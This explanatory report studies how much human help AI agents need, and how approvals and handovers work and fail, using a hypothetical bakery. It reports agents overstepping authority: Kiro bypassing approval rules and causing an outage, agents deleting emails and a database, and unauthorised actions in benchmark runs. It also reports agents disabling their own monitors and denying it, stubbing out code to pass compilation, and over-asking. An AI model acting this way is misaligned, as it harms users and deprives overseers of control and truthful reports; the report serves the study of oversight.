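- How many other agents or businesses were in the trial, and what happened to them?
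- Do the accounts include wages, rent and the cost of running the model?
- Who would have had to pay if a customer had sued?

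## Measuring how much human help was needed and what it costs in time

The simplest way to summarise a log of human actions, like the one from the sourdough trial, is to count the entries, but a count gives a signature the same weight as a redesigned business plan. *CowPilot* (2025), a framework in which people and agents browse the web together, counts everything a person does before the agent resumes as one intervention, whether that is one click or thirty.

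Human minutes, waiting time and the information a person supplies all capture things the count leaves out. Waiting time here runs from when a step is ready for a person until that person starts on it. The bakery figures below are invented.

| Measure | Question it answers | Owner signs a lease the agent prepared | Owner redesigns the agent's kitchen plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interventions | How often must someone be reachable? | 1 | 1 |
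| Human minutes | How much of a person's time does the project use? | 5 | 180 |
| Waiting time | How long does the step sit before the person starts? | 2 days | 1 hour |
| Information supplied | How much did the person know that the agent lacked? | Almost none | A lot |

The number of human interventions can fall while the time people spend helping rises. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that interventions per Claude Code session among its own staff fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025, while the agent's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. That is probably real progress. But if the average intervention had grown from two minutes to four, people would have spent more time helping per session than before. The count also combines different kinds of help. Of Claude Code's pauses, 35% were to offer a choice between approaches, 12% to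 ask for missing credentials or access, and 11% to ask for approval. A better model might pause less often to offer choices, but a person would still have to supply missing credentials or access.

Supervision time is hard to log, unlike the time it takes to sign something. Sumner watched the agents translate Bun for most of eleven days, and it isn't obvious how much of that time to count. Crandall and Goodrich faced this problem in robotics more than twenty years ago, and in *Measuring the Intelligence of a Robot and its Interface* they used secondary tasks to measure how much attention a robot takes. If an operator gets little else done while running the robot, it is taking most of their attention.

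It also helps to record what the human minutes were spent on. Liang (2026), in *The Novelty Bottleneck*, divides human effort into specifying what is wanted, checking the output, correcting errors and splitting the job into pieces. Automated tests can reduce the checking, but not the work of specifying what the owner wants. Liang's model predicts that better agents will reduce total human effort, but that a job twice as big will still take about twice as much, unless the effort for all four parts falls to zero. Liang concedes that this prediction could fail if agents learn during a task. The model also leaves out physical work and regulatory delays, so it would miss much of what delays a project like a bakery.

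### Bits of expert help

Information theory can measure how much information a person's help gave the agent. The unit is the bit, which is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely. Phuong and colleagues at Google DeepMind used this measure for AI agents in 2024, in evaluations of dangerous capabilities. The model proposes several next actions, an expert picks one, and a choice among *N* options counts as log₂ *N* bits of help.

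Suppose the bakery's agent gets stuck five times while building an online shop. Each time, it proposes eight next actions and a web developer picks one. Each pick supplies log₂ 8 = 3 bits, so the developer supplies 15 bits in total. If only one of the 8⁵ = 32,768 possible sequences of picks leads to a working shop, an agent that picked at random from its own proposals would succeed about once in 32,768 runs. If a later model needs help only twice, it gets 6 bits, and picking at random would succeed about once in 64 runs. A pass-or-fail test would score both models the same because neither can build the shop alone, but the second is much closer to doing so.

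The 15 bits are an upper limit. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) proves that choosing one of *N* fixed candidates conveys at most log₂ *N* bits, and less if the expert's choice is predictable. The method fails if all eight proposals are bad, because the expert then has to write something. Claude Shannon estimated in 1951 that English carries roughly one bit per letter, so one typed sentence can convey more information than all five choices combined.

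A small amount of information, which a log would count as one intervention, can greatly change the result. In *Memphis* (2026), one of OpenAI's Sol models ran a simulated project to get lamps made. It produced an average of 1.0 lamps per trial without help and 9.2 with a hint about where to buy parts, who could wire them and which stands worked well. Without the hint, the agent rejected suitable folding stands because it compared their price with that of an electrical part instead of with its budget.

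A test can also include human help that nobody thinks to count. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (2026) describes evaluations that divide a task into milestones and start the agent from a prepared state at each one. Whoever prepares these states does some of the agent's work without making any choice that adds to the total number of bits.

Bits are a good measure of help with ability limits, where the agent lacks knowledge or judgement that a person can supply. They don't measure help with permission limits. When the owner takes a selfie for the bank, she tells the agent nothing about how to open an account, but the account can't be opened without her. An approval is a choice between yes and no, so it carries at most one bit. If she says yes 99 times in 100, it carries about 0.08 bits on average, even if the project waits a day for it. A random six-digit code from her phone carries almost 20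 bits, more than the web developer supplied, though anyone holding the phone could read it out. Testers should therefore give the agent every credential before they start and count only the advice.

### What four human hours do to a 100-hour project

Suppose a project takes people 100 hours. An agent can do 96 hours of that work 20 times faster, but people must do the other four hours. The agent's part then takes 4.8 hours, so the whole project takes 8.8 hours and is 11.4 times faster. Even if an agent worked instantly, the four human hours would remain, so the project could be at most 25 times faster.

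In general, if a share *h* of the original time stays human and the rest goes *s* times faster, then

speed-up = 1 / (*h* + (1 − *h*)/*s*),

which can never exceed 1/*h*. Engineers call this Amdahl's law, after a 1967 argument about the limits of adding processors to a computer. *Between Spark and Silicon* (2026) applies it to chip design. If writing a candidate design takes 20% of the time and an agent does it 20 times faster, the whole job becomes only 1.235 times faster.

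Waiting for people also adds time. If the project needs one approval before the work starts and another after it ends, and each takes 24 hours, the project takes 48 hours longer.

| | People only | Agent 20 times faster | Agent that works instantly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work an agent can do | 96 hours | 4.8 hours | 0 hours |
| Work that stays human | 4 hours | 4 hours | 4 hours |
| Waiting for two approvals | 48 hours | 48 hours | 48 hours |
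| Total | 148 hours | 56.8 hours | 52 hours |
| Speed-up | | 2.6 times | 2.8 times |

With the agent, waiting now takes up 85% of the project's time. Doubling the agent's speed would save another 2.4 hours, while removing one of the waits would save 24 hours. The approvals might take only two minutes each, so they would add almost nothing to a log of human minutes.

These sums assume that every step waits for the one before, which isn't true of the bakery.

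Measured speed-ups also depend on when timing starts and stops. *NeuDiff Agent* (2026) reports that an agent for working out crystal structures from neutron data cut a job from 435 minutes to about 86.5, making it about five times faster. The paper usefully splits the total into user time and machine time. But the total covers only the period from the user's first request to the finished data file, so it excludes any wait for a person before or after.

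### How long agents wait for people

The best data come from programming, where agents keep timestamped logs. *TraceLab* (Zhu, Jacob and colleagues, 2026) collected 4,265 sessions from 43 developers who used Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex. Gaps before the user's next message made up 92.3% of the elapsed time. *From LLM Inference to Agentic Workloads* (2026) covers 35,037 sessions with another coding agent and found that the median session was active for 20% of its lifetime.

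The gaps that Zhu and colleagues label "human thinking" make up nine-tenths of the time, but that share may overstate how much people delay the work. During a gap, a developer may have been asleep, or may have had what they needed and left the session open. When the researchers count at most one hour of each gap, the share falls to 64.3%. The median gap was 1.4 minutes and the average 46.7, so a small number of very long gaps account for most of the time. Someone planning a project would therefore save more time by finding and shortening those long gaps than by halving a typical wait of 1.4 minutes.

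Code review is closer to the approvals in the 100-hour project, because the finished work has to wait for somebody else. Osmani's *Agentic Code Review* cites March 2026 data from the company Faros AI on 22,000 developers. As their teams moved from low to high use of AI, the time before a first review roughly doubled, and the median review took more than five times as long. The software company Larridin warns that a benchmark that looks widely applicable, 5.3 times longer for AI-assisted code, measures only the time before a reviewer starts. The distinction matters because a team might shorten that wait by assigning reviewers sooner, but might need smaller batches of code to speed up the reviewing itself.

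In public software projects, by contrast, *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) finds that agents' pull requests were merged faster than people's in every month it studied. But a pull request can be merged quickly because nobody reviewed it. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) finds that about 84% of agents' pull requests in popular projects had no recorded review or only reviews by other agents, although some maintainers may have read the code without commenting. When people do review AI-written code, they seem to put more work into it. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which AI-written code took 11.8% more rounds than human-written code.

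### Why a queue can grow when each task gets quicker

Bartolucci and Vivo (2026), in *Queue & AI*, use a standard result from queueing theory to show how AI can reduce the human time per task and still lengthen the wait. For one reviewer and requests that arrive at random,

average wait = ρ/(1 − ρ) × (1 + *c*²)/2 × *m*.

Here *m* is the average time a request takes the reviewer, ρ is the share of her time that requests fill, and *c*² measures how much request times vary (their variance divided by *m*²). The first factor rises steeply as she gets busier, from 1 when requests fill half her time to 9 when they fill nine-tenths of it.

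Suppose the bakery's accountant gets one request an hour on average, and each takes exactly 30 minutes. The average wait is 15 minutes. Once an agent starts drafting the accounts, nine requests in ten take her only 10 minutes, but the tenth takes 160 because a mistake slips through and she has to fix it later. Her average falls to 25 minutes per request, but the average wait rises to about 38 minutes because requests that arrive during a long repair have to wait for her to finish it.

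An owner who tracked only human minutes would think the agent had helped. She should also record how long requests wait and count later repairs as part of the original request. A shorter queue may mean that reviewers are checking less, which Bartolucci and Vivo show an overloaded reviewer has reason to do.

### Cutting the wait, and what it costs in checking

The easiest improvement is to prepare documents early. If an approver sends a file back because a certificate is missing, the 24-hour wait starts again and the 56.8-hour project takes 80.8 hours. An agent can assemble the file days ahead and compare it with the approver's checklist. If the rent changes after that, the approver may decide based on the old figure unless somebody makes sure they see the new one.

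Other changes remove a wait or put it to use.

| Change to the 56.8-hour project | New total | What it gives up in checking |
|---|---|---|
| The agent does all its work during the first wait | 52 hours | The approver decides on the plan after the work is done, when it is harder to refuse |
| One decision at the start covers both approvals | 32.8 hours | Nobody approves the finished result |
| Authority granted in advance replaces the first approval | 32.8 hours | Nobody considers this particular plan before work starts |
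| Authority granted in advance replaces both approvals | 8.8 hours | Nobody checks the plan or the result before it takes effect |

Grouping approvals works well when the requests are ready at about the same time. If the owner instead handles all requests on Friday afternoons, she is interrupted less often, but a request that arrives on Friday evening waits a week. She may also look less closely at the ninth request in a list than if it had arrived alone.

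Granting authority in advance saves the most time, but only for approvals the owner can waive. If she lets the agent spend €250 without asking, it still has to pass the bank's identity check. She can make up for some of the lost checking by reviewing a sample of purchases afterwards, as long as the purchases can be undone.

Running other steps during a wait saves at most 4.8 hours in this example, because that is all the work the agent has. The saving is larger when two waits can overlap. If the bank and the food authority each take a week and neither needs the other's answer, applying to both on the same day saves a week. But the owner can then no longer stop after the first refusal, and may have paid the second application fee for nothing.

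An agent can also keep working while it waits for an answer. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (Wang, Liu and Wang, 2026) models an agent that lacks one fact, which may or may not be in its records. The model assigns separate penalties to notifying a person, getting an answer and waiting. Suppose the bakery's agent is choosing an oven and doesn't know whether the kitchen has gas. If it has nothing else to do, it may be best to search the owner's emails before bothering her. If it still has delivery prices to compare, it may be better to ask at once and compare prices in the meantime. In one of the paper's numerical examples, having other work raises the chance that the person has to answer from 50% to 75%, even though asking at once has the lower overall penalty. Judging agents by how rarely they ask would give the better policy a worse score. In practice, the agent may misjudge which work is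 independent of the answer, and spend the wait comparing delivery prices for gas ovens that the kitchen can't use.

When several agents need help, they compete for the owner's attention. Wang and colleagues show that no score based on each task alone can always pick the right question to answer first. For example, two agents may need her, one with a more urgent question whose answer it will probably find in her emails, and one that is unlikely to find its answer. With only these two, she might start with the urgent question. If a third agent has a question that only she can answer, it can be better to start with the other question, because the first agent will probably find its own answer in the meantime and she can then help the third.

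## Handing a step to a person when agents do not stop or approvers do not check

In a handover, an agent stops and passes a step to a person. This can fail if the agent carries on without asking, or if the person approves the step without checking it.

Suppose the bakery's agent has found a suitable oven, and the supplier wants a nonrefundable €4,000 deposit. A good handover has five parts.

| Part | What the agent does about the oven |
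|---|---|
| Recognise the step | Notices that the deposit is above its spending limit and can't be undone |
| Stop before acting | Fills in the order but doesn't pay |
| Say what it needs and why | Asks the owner to approve €4,000, because the supplier keeps the deposit if she cancels |
| Give her enough to decide | Adds the total price, the best alternative, the Friday deadline and the fact that it hasn't confirmed the kitchen's power supply |
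| Resume correctly | Checks that the price hasn't changed, then pays once, for that oven only |

If the message read only "Proceed with oven order?", she would find out about the power supply only after paying. The same could happen if the message described all 40 ovens the agent considered, because she might stop reading before the line about the power supply.

The wording of an agent's question also affects whether it acts after getting approval. *DelegationBench* (Pochampally, 2026) ran agents through simulated tasks and replied "Yes, go ahead with that action" whenever one stopped with a question. Agents that had only asked for permission then acted in 117 of 120 cases. Those that had offered an alternative acted 65% of the time, and those that had asked about timing acted a third of the time. The agents were arguably right to hesitate, since "yes" doesn't answer "today or on Monday?".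 An agent that expects a one-word reply should ask one thing at a time.

### Noticing that a fact is missing

*HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues, 2026) is the best-known test of whether agents ask for help. It comes from Scale AI, a company that supplies training data and evaluations to AI developers. The benchmark uses 300 programming and database tasks that leading models could usually solve, with three to five gaps added to each. The gaps are missing facts, ambiguous requests and contradictory instructions. For example, one task asks for the number of "quick pit stops" without saying how quick.

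The agent can question a tool that stands in for a knowledgeable colleague. The tool answers questions that target one of the gaps and replies "irrelevant question" to any others. Most gaps become apparent only after the work has begun. On database tasks, Claude Opus 4.6 asked about 61% of the gaps when it could explore the database, and about 11% when it could read the task but not explore the database.

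The score penalises both silence and pestering. If *P* is the share of the agent's questions that hit a gap, and *R* is the share of the gaps it asks about, then

Ask-F1 = 2 × *P* × *R* / (*P* + *R*).

An agent that finds four of five gaps by asking 50 questions has *R* = 80% but *P* = 8%, so it scores 14.5%. If it found the same four gaps with five questions, it would score 80%.

The four models in the spring 2026 study solved 86–91% of the database tasks in at least one of three tries when they were given all the facts, and 5–39% when they had to ask for them. On the programming tasks, the rate fell from 67–85% to 1–9%. The two GPT models rarely asked anything. Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes wrote in its reasoning that it was stuck and then submitted its work anyway.

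These pass rates make the agents look worse at asking than they are, because a task counts as solved only if the agent closes every gap. An agent with an 80% chance of asking about each of four gaps would ask about all four only 41% of the time. In a real project, one missed question might matter much less, or the owner might notice it.

Newer models do far better. In early December 2026, Scale Labs' *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* ranking had Muse Wonder 1.0 in first place with about 80 and Claude Fable 5.2 in second with 77, while Claude Opus 4.6 had 38. The ranking has no stated measure, and the text beside it gives Opus a different score, so these numbers can be compared with each other but not with the spring percentages. Trinh and colleagues also showed that training can teach this skill. A smaller model rewarded for asking relevant questions asked better ones and solved more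 tasks. Training on either database or programming tasks also helped it with the other.

### Noticing that permission is missing

An agent can have all the facts it needs about the oven and still lack permission to pay for it. HiL-Bench tests for missing facts, while DelegationBench separates missing facts from missing permission. In each of its 156 short scenarios, a model may act, ask for permission, ask for a fact or refuse. Most scenarios come in pairs that differ in one feature. In one pair, the user asks the agent to clean up generated files. The agent is about to move a picture to the Trash in one scenario, where it stays recoverable for 30 days, and to delete it permanently in the other.

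Pochampally first showed ten models scenarios with a proposed action and asked what they would do. He then gave them 48 of those scenarios as tasks to carry out with simulated tools. All ten stopped to ask less often when carrying out the tasks. For Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, the rate fell from 47.5% to 4.2%. The cause is unclear because the second test also differed in other ways, such as never mentioning permission. Still, an owner shouldn't rely on an agent's answer about whether it would check with her before paying. She would learn more by giving it a dummy payment and watching.

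The three models that Pochampally tested made the right choice at least 97% of the time when a written policy settled the matter. A clear rule such as "Ask me before any payment that the seller won't refund" is therefore a better instruction than "use your judgement". But those test cases were short, and an agent may lose track of a rule during a long project.

In *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested whether agents take actions the user hasn't authorised, such as deleting emails when she asked only which ones she could delete. They ran four models through 286 tasks in several configurations, for a total of 6,864 runs, and found unauthorised actions in 19.2% of them. Nearly all of these runs also completed the task, so an owner who checks only whether the job is done would miss most of these cases. More reasoning time made no overall difference.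 On matched tasks, agents took unauthorised actions in 23.5% of runs with ordinary task pressures, compared with 17.6% of runs with malicious instructions.

Agents overstepped in 14.0% of runs when they asked the user a question before finishing, compared with 21.6% when they didn't ask. The difference remained after the researchers adjusted for the model, its tools and the kind of work. This doesn't prove that asking prevents overstepping, because some tasks may make it more obvious that the agent should ask.

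The tasks behind the 19.2% are based on 44 documented cases of agents exceeding their authority. Every task therefore contains a temptation, so the figure isn't an estimate for everyday errands either. However, it counts only unauthorised actions that were listed in advance, and may have missed others.

Agents can also ask too often. In DelegationBench, the models held back in 19–29% of the cases where most of the human annotators would have gone ahead. The annotators were three computer science students who often disagreed, so the exact figures deserve little weight. But Pochampally also cites another benchmark, SteerBench-Work, in which models had to judge proposed actions, and they wrongly held up authorised work far more often than they let unsafe work through. An agent this cautious asks the owner so many questions that she is more likely to stop reading them.

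### Approvals that nobody gave

Some agents don't ask because they mistake something else for the answer. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) sorted 695 reported incidents into 12 kinds of failure. In 261 incidents, the system did more than the user had asked for or reached further than the user understood. In 42, somebody tried to stop the system or take over and couldn't. The counts include only incidents that journalists and volunteers recorded, so they don't measure how often each failure happens. About two-thirds of the incidents involved systems that did little on their own, such as chatbots.

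An agent that works from its own notes can come to treat something as approved when nobody approved it. Suppose the owner writes, "The oven looks good, I'll ask my partner." The agent records "owner likes the oven", shortens this a week later to "oven agreed", and then pays. *Agent Memory Is a Surface for Endogenous Authorization Laundering* studies this kind of risk. In one set of simulated finance tasks from that 2026 paper, agents faced pressure that gave them no new authority. They took unauthorised actions in 7% of cases when their free-text memory had been written in one go, and in 26% when it had grown through successive updates. This is only one experiment, but it supports storing approvals word for word, with a date, and separately from the agent's summaries.

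An agent can also borrow a person's identity, as the café's agent did when it signed emails with employees' names. It can do this without forging anything if it has the person's access rights. Wang and colleagues describe how Amazon's coding agent Kiro inherited an engineer's rights while fixing a bug. Production changes normally needed two people's approval, but those rights let Kiro bypass the rule, and it took a cloud service in mainland China offline for about 13 hours. An agent with its own account and narrower rights would have had to stop.

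Sometimes an agent interprets a routine instruction too broadly. An owner who tells her agent to "stop the notifications during dinner" doesn't mean it may switch off the bank's fraud alerts. In October 2026, OpenAI disclosed two roughly similar cases, in which agents doing internal coding jobs weakened the systems that monitored them. The Korea Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors* (2026) reports that OpenAI couldn't yet tell whether the agents had followed instructions overzealously or tended to evade monitoring. One of the agents then denied what it had done, so its account would have misled anyone who relied on it. According to Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI Says Its AI Agents Weakened Internal Monitoring System* (2026), OpenAI didn't rank these among its most severe incidents.

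Being able to interrupt an agent is a poor substitute for having it hand the step to a person. One user in Wang and colleagues' collection watched an agent delete her emails and used her phone to tell it repeatedly to stop. It carried on until she reached her computer and ended the program, by which time more than 200 emails were gone. In another case, a coding agent deleted a company's production database and its backups in about nine seconds. Nobody could have read the log and reacted in that time, so only a check before the deletion would have helped.

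### Why people approve without checking

Even when an agent stops and explains its request well, the person may not examine it. Two possible causes are automation bias, the tendency to accept a system's suggestion even when it is wrong, and approval fatigue, the loss of attention after approving many requests. Sending fewer requests should reduce the fatigue but may leave the bias. An owner who gets one well-written recommendation a week may still trust it too much.

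*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) argues that supervising agents makes people worse at supervising them. The user has to pursue her own goal while watching an agent that produces plans and messages faster than she can read them. Because the agent is usually right, she slips into quick, habitual judgements. She also gets less practice at the work the agent now does, so she becomes less able to spot a mistake. Lisanne Bainbridge described this problem in 1983 as an "irony of automation", in which operators become less prepared to take over as the machine gets better.

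The argument is more convincing about attention than about lasting loss of skill. Decades of research on automation show that people monitor reliable machines poorly. Much of the newer evidence on AI comes from users' own reports or from other activities, such as writing essays, so it may not apply to someone who approves flour orders. Mitchell and colleagues want developers to slow users down at important moments, and employers to rotate overseers and keep their skills in use. A bakery's sole owner has nobody to rotate with, but she could still do the ordering herself one week in ten.

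Better displays might help, but the evidence so far is discouraging. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies, each with 12 participants, on an agent that uses a web browser. In the first study, employees of a large technology company handled three tasks at once with the agent's help. Excluding attempts that ran out of time or hit technical faults, they got one of nine pizza orders wrong, and also got wrong ten of twelve calculations of what a family would save with annual aquarium passes. The agent listed its steps in detail, but people found the list tiring and missed small errors that changed the result.

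The second study compared three ways of summarising the agent's work. Participants caught the fewest errors when shown a flowchart of the process and the most when shown a summary of what the task required. People who accepted a wrong answer often explained that the agent's approach had been reasonable. A request to the bakery's owner should therefore list what the oven must have and what the agent has assumed, rather than describe how the agent searched.

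In the third study, a new interface built on these lessons helped people find errors faster, by about two-thirds of a standard deviation, but their accuracy barely changed. When they missed an error, they were more confident that the agent was right than people using the older display. Twelve participants are too few to rule out a moderate gain in accuracy, but the study shows that a clearer summary can make approvers more confident in work that contains errors.

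In Anthropic's study of agent autonomy, new users of Claude Code chose to let the agent run without approving each action in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users did so in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted more often, in about 9% of turns (the agent's work between two user messages), against 5% for new users. Experienced users seem to have replaced approving each action with watching the agent, which can be sensible for code because a programmer can usually undo a change. Anthropic has separately reported that users approve 93% of Claude Code's permission requests.

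All these figures come from one company's records of one programming tool. They can't show whether anyone read a request before approving it, or whether 93% was too high. People who keep using the tool for hundreds of sessions may have been more trusting from the start.

### Two bad requests among 200

Suppose the bakery has grown into a chain whose agents send a manager 200 requests a day. Two of the requests are bad, say a duplicate invoice and a payment to the wrong account, and she catches 30% of bad requests.

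On an average day she stops 0.6 bad requests and approves 1.4. If she catches each one independently, the chance that at least one gets through is 1 − 0.3², or 91%. Over 20 working days, she stops 12 bad requests and approves 28. She will probably remember the 12 as proof that her checking works, and may never learn that the other 28 were bad.

Telling her to be more careful has a price. The catch rates below are invented.

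| Arrangement | Her time per day | Bad requests that get through per day |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody checks | None | 2 |
| She spends 5 seconds on each of 200 and catches 30% | 17 minutes | 1.4 |
| She spends 2 minutes on each of 200 and catches 80% | 6 hours 40 minutes | 0.4 |
| She sees only the 20 riskiest, for 5 minutes each, and catches 80%; both bad ones are among them | 1 hour 40 minutes | 0.4 |
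| The same, but only one bad request is among the 20 | 1 hour 40 minutes | 1.2 |

Checking every request properly would take nearly her whole working day, and she would probably not stay alert. If the sorting is good, sending her only the riskiest requests works as well and takes a quarter of the time. If the sorting misses one of the two, she spends six times as long as she does now for a small improvement, so somebody should check a random sample of the 180 requests she never sees.

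### Signs in the records

Each of these failures leaves different traces.

| Failure | What to look for |
|---|---|
| The agent invents an approval | Its log mentions one, but the person sent no message and clicked nothing |
| It acts in a person's name | The message or approval carries her name but came from the agent's session |
| It stretches a routine instruction | The only instruction behind the action was about something else |
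| It asks about everything | It could have found many of the answers in its files, or the answer is always yes |
| The approver doesn't check | Approvals take seconds, attachments stay unopened, refusals are close to zero and planted errors pass |

These checks need records that the agent can't edit, such as the email server's or the bank's.

Approval times are the easiest sign to collect of whether approvers are checking, but they are easy to misread. Five seconds is enough to check a routine flour order at the usual price, but not to read a 30-page lease. The time should be measured from when the person opens the request, because a request that waited overnight may still have received only a glance.

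A refusal rate means little unless one knows how many requests were bad, because even a perfect approver would refuse nothing if the agents made no mistakes. In the example, a perfect approver would refuse 1% of requests, the actual manager refuses 0.3%, and someone who never looks refuses none. In a single day, that might be two refusals, one and none, which is too few to tell the three apart, but over 20 days it would be about 40, 12 and none.

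Planted errors give more direct evidence. Airports insert pictures of weapons into X-ray images of luggage to see whether screeners notice. The chain could similarly slip in an invoice with one wrong digit in the account number, and block the payment if the manager approves it. It would need many such invoices, because if she catches three of ten, her true catch rate could be anywhere from about 7% to 65%, at the 95% confidence level. The planted errors should also resemble the mistakes the agents really make, since an obviously fake invoice would test very little.

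### Whether to keep an approval that nobody examines

If the records show that an approver hardly looks, the business has to decide whether the approval is worth keeping. One reason to keep it is that a named person has to answer for the result. It also forces the agent to pause, and an inattentive approver may still notice something outrageous. When the stakes are high, even an approver who catches only 30% of mistakes can be worth the cost. With the earlier figures for the €4,000 oven deposit, asking that approver would save €60 on average and cost €25.

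Critics reply that such an approval can be worse than none because other people rely on it. An accountant may skip her own check because the manager has already approved the invoice. Ben Green, who studies how governments use algorithms, argues that requiring human oversight of government algorithms can legitimise flawed ones when the people involved can't do what the rules expect of them. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues likewise warn of an "illusion of accountability". People may also blame the wrong person, such as a manager who had five seconds to review each request. The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for a human who takes the blame for an automated system they barely controlled.

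For most business purchases, the need to hold someone responsible is a weak reason to require a person's approval each time, because the company usually has to pay anyway and the owner can sign a standing limit instead of 200 separate requests. It is a stronger reason where the law requires a particular professional to decide. But approving a case without examining it may not meet that requirement, as under the European rules on automated decisions, so the professional should have fewer cases and more time.

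Wang and colleagues object to the assumption that having an approval step covers the risk, not to approval steps themselves. On that view, the chain would drop approval for small orders it can return, rely on spending limits for those, and use the time saved to examine deposits and new payees.

An approver who misses every planted error still holds up the project until they click, so the approval belongs on a list of steps that depend on a human. The list should record that the step needs only a click, not anyone's judgement. Unless a law or outside party requires the approval, the owner could remove it without losing any real checking.

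## How the human part changes from one generation of systems to the next

A list of the steps that need a human describes one agent working under one set of rules. It can go out of date when somebody updates the model, adds a tool or changes a law. These changes often arrive together, so it takes some care to tell which of them removed a step.

### Repeating the same project with a new model

A fair comparison changes the model and leaves everything else alone. If the bakery's owner wants to repeat her sourdough trial with a newer model, she can:

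1. Save the starting state of the old trial, including the files, the inbox, the budget and the instructions.
2. Give the new model the same tools, credentials and spending limits, and hold her staff to the same rules about helping.
3. Run both models several times in the same week, because websites change.
4. Sort every step again from scratch, including the ones the old agent completed.
5. Only then change the tools or permissions, one at a time.

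The fourth item matters because steps can be added to the list as well as removed from it. For example, a newer model may refuse to enter an invented birth date that an older one would have entered.

Repeated runs reduce the effect of luck but don't remove it. If the old model completes a step in 12 of 20 runs and the new one in 15, the difference could easily be chance, because two equally good models would differ by at least that much about 40% of the time.

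Suppose the owner has time to test both models with both sets of tools. These invented figures show how many of the project's 40 steps needed a person:

| | Old tools | New tools |
|---|---|---|
| Old model | 14 | 9 |
| New model | 11 | 7 |

The new model removed three human steps with the old tools and two with the new ones, while the new tools alone removed five. Someone who saw only the 14 and the 7 might credit the new model with removing all seven. A change in the law can mislead in the same way. When Utah's prescription pilot stops requiring a doctor's approval in advance, that step will leave the list even if the AI hasn't changed.

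The port of Bun is hard to credit to the model alone. Sumner used a pre-release version of Claude Fable 5, but he also used a Claude Code feature that kept 64 copies of the model working together. Without that feature, he would have had to write the software to do this himself.

If the owner tests every model with the same tools, tools built around an old model's weaknesses may hold a new one back. She can report two results for each model, one with the old tools and one with the best tools she can find for it. If she plans to reuse the log of her first trial, she should also keep it private, because a published log might end up in a later model's training data.

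### METR's time horizon

The best-known measure of how ability limits move is the time horizon, from the research group METR. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines the 50% time horizon as the length of task, in human working time, that a model is predicted to complete half the time. METR pays skilled people to attempt tasks in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, and uses their times as a measure of difficulty. It then fits a curve to each model's results. If a task takes a person time *t* and the model's horizon is *H*, the curve has the form

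chance of success = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*H*)ᵇ),

where *b* sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *H*, the chance is 50%.

The horizon measures how hard a task is, not how long an agent can work unattended. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

| Model | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|
| GPT-5 | About 2 hours 17 minutes, on METR's original tasks |
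| Claude Opus 4.5 | About 5 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | About 12 hours |
| GPT-6 Astra | About a work week |

The two Claude figures come from *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) and are for models released only two and a half months apart. In January 2026, Cotra's median forecast for the horizon at the end of the year was 24 hours. The latest value comes from METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), which added longer and more open-ended tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites a report that the horizon now doubles about every 3.6 months. At that pace it would grow 32-fold during an 18-month project, so its planners should expect to sort the ability limits again several times.

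The individual values are much less certain than the trend. The 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. When METR (2026) expanded its set of tasks from 170 to 228 in January, GPT-5's horizon rose by 55% and the horizon of one version of GPT-4 fell by 57%, although neither model had changed. METR had measured human times for only 5 of the 31 tasks that take eight hours or more. In March, METR (2026) corrected a modelling mistake, and the correction lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20%.

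Outside analysts have found similar problems. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) recalculated the results with more realistic uncertainty about the human times. The doubling time changed by less than 10%, but a systematic error in those times could shift a model's horizon by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) found that tasks that take humans 2 to 30 minutes are about equally hard for AI. Going from a 3-minute horizon to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

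An owner who needs an agent to succeed on the first try should also consider tasks much shorter than the 50% horizon. If *b* were 1, a model with a 40-hour horizon would have an 80% chance of completing a 10-hour task, and a 99% chance only on tasks of about 24 minutes. METR publishes 80% horizons but not 99% horizons, which would require many more tasks to measure.

She also can't use the horizon to predict which of her own steps an agent will complete. On tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. METR's tasks have clear instructions and answers that can be checked automatically, and none of them requires a selfie. Agents do worse on messier work.

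### What people still do in software

People have moved furthest from doing the work themselves in software, where an agent can often test its own work. During the port of Bun, Sumner mostly corrected the agents' instructions, not their code. For example, when he asked for code that would compile, the agents replaced troublesome functions with empty stand-ins. He told the reviewing agents to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph to justify it, and the problem stopped within hours.

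The speed of the port also removed some human work that a test of coding ability would not include. The Pragmatic Engineer's *What can we learn from Bun's rapid Rust rewrite with AI?* describes how a rewrite planned for nine months typically takes 18 or more, because colleagues keep adding features to the old program until a manager persuades everyone to stop. An eleven-day rewrite requires far less negotiation over when to stop adding features.

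People still had to decide whether to trust the result. Sumner merged the new code once he was confident enough to commit to it, but didn't yet consider it ready for release. Since then, software has searched Bun for bugs around the clock and sent them to Claude, which proposes fixes for people to review.

In such reviews, people sometimes reject the agent's work. In *Optimizing a 200,000-line Python codebase overnight with Gemini 4 Argon* (Weale, Yang and Biernat, 2026), an agent worked unsupervised for 11 hours to speed up one of Google's programs. Google's engineers shipped two of its improvements, one of which cut a slow step by about 40% in long sessions, and rejected four others. The program had nearly 17,000 automated tests, so the engineers evidently judged the changes on more than whether they passed.

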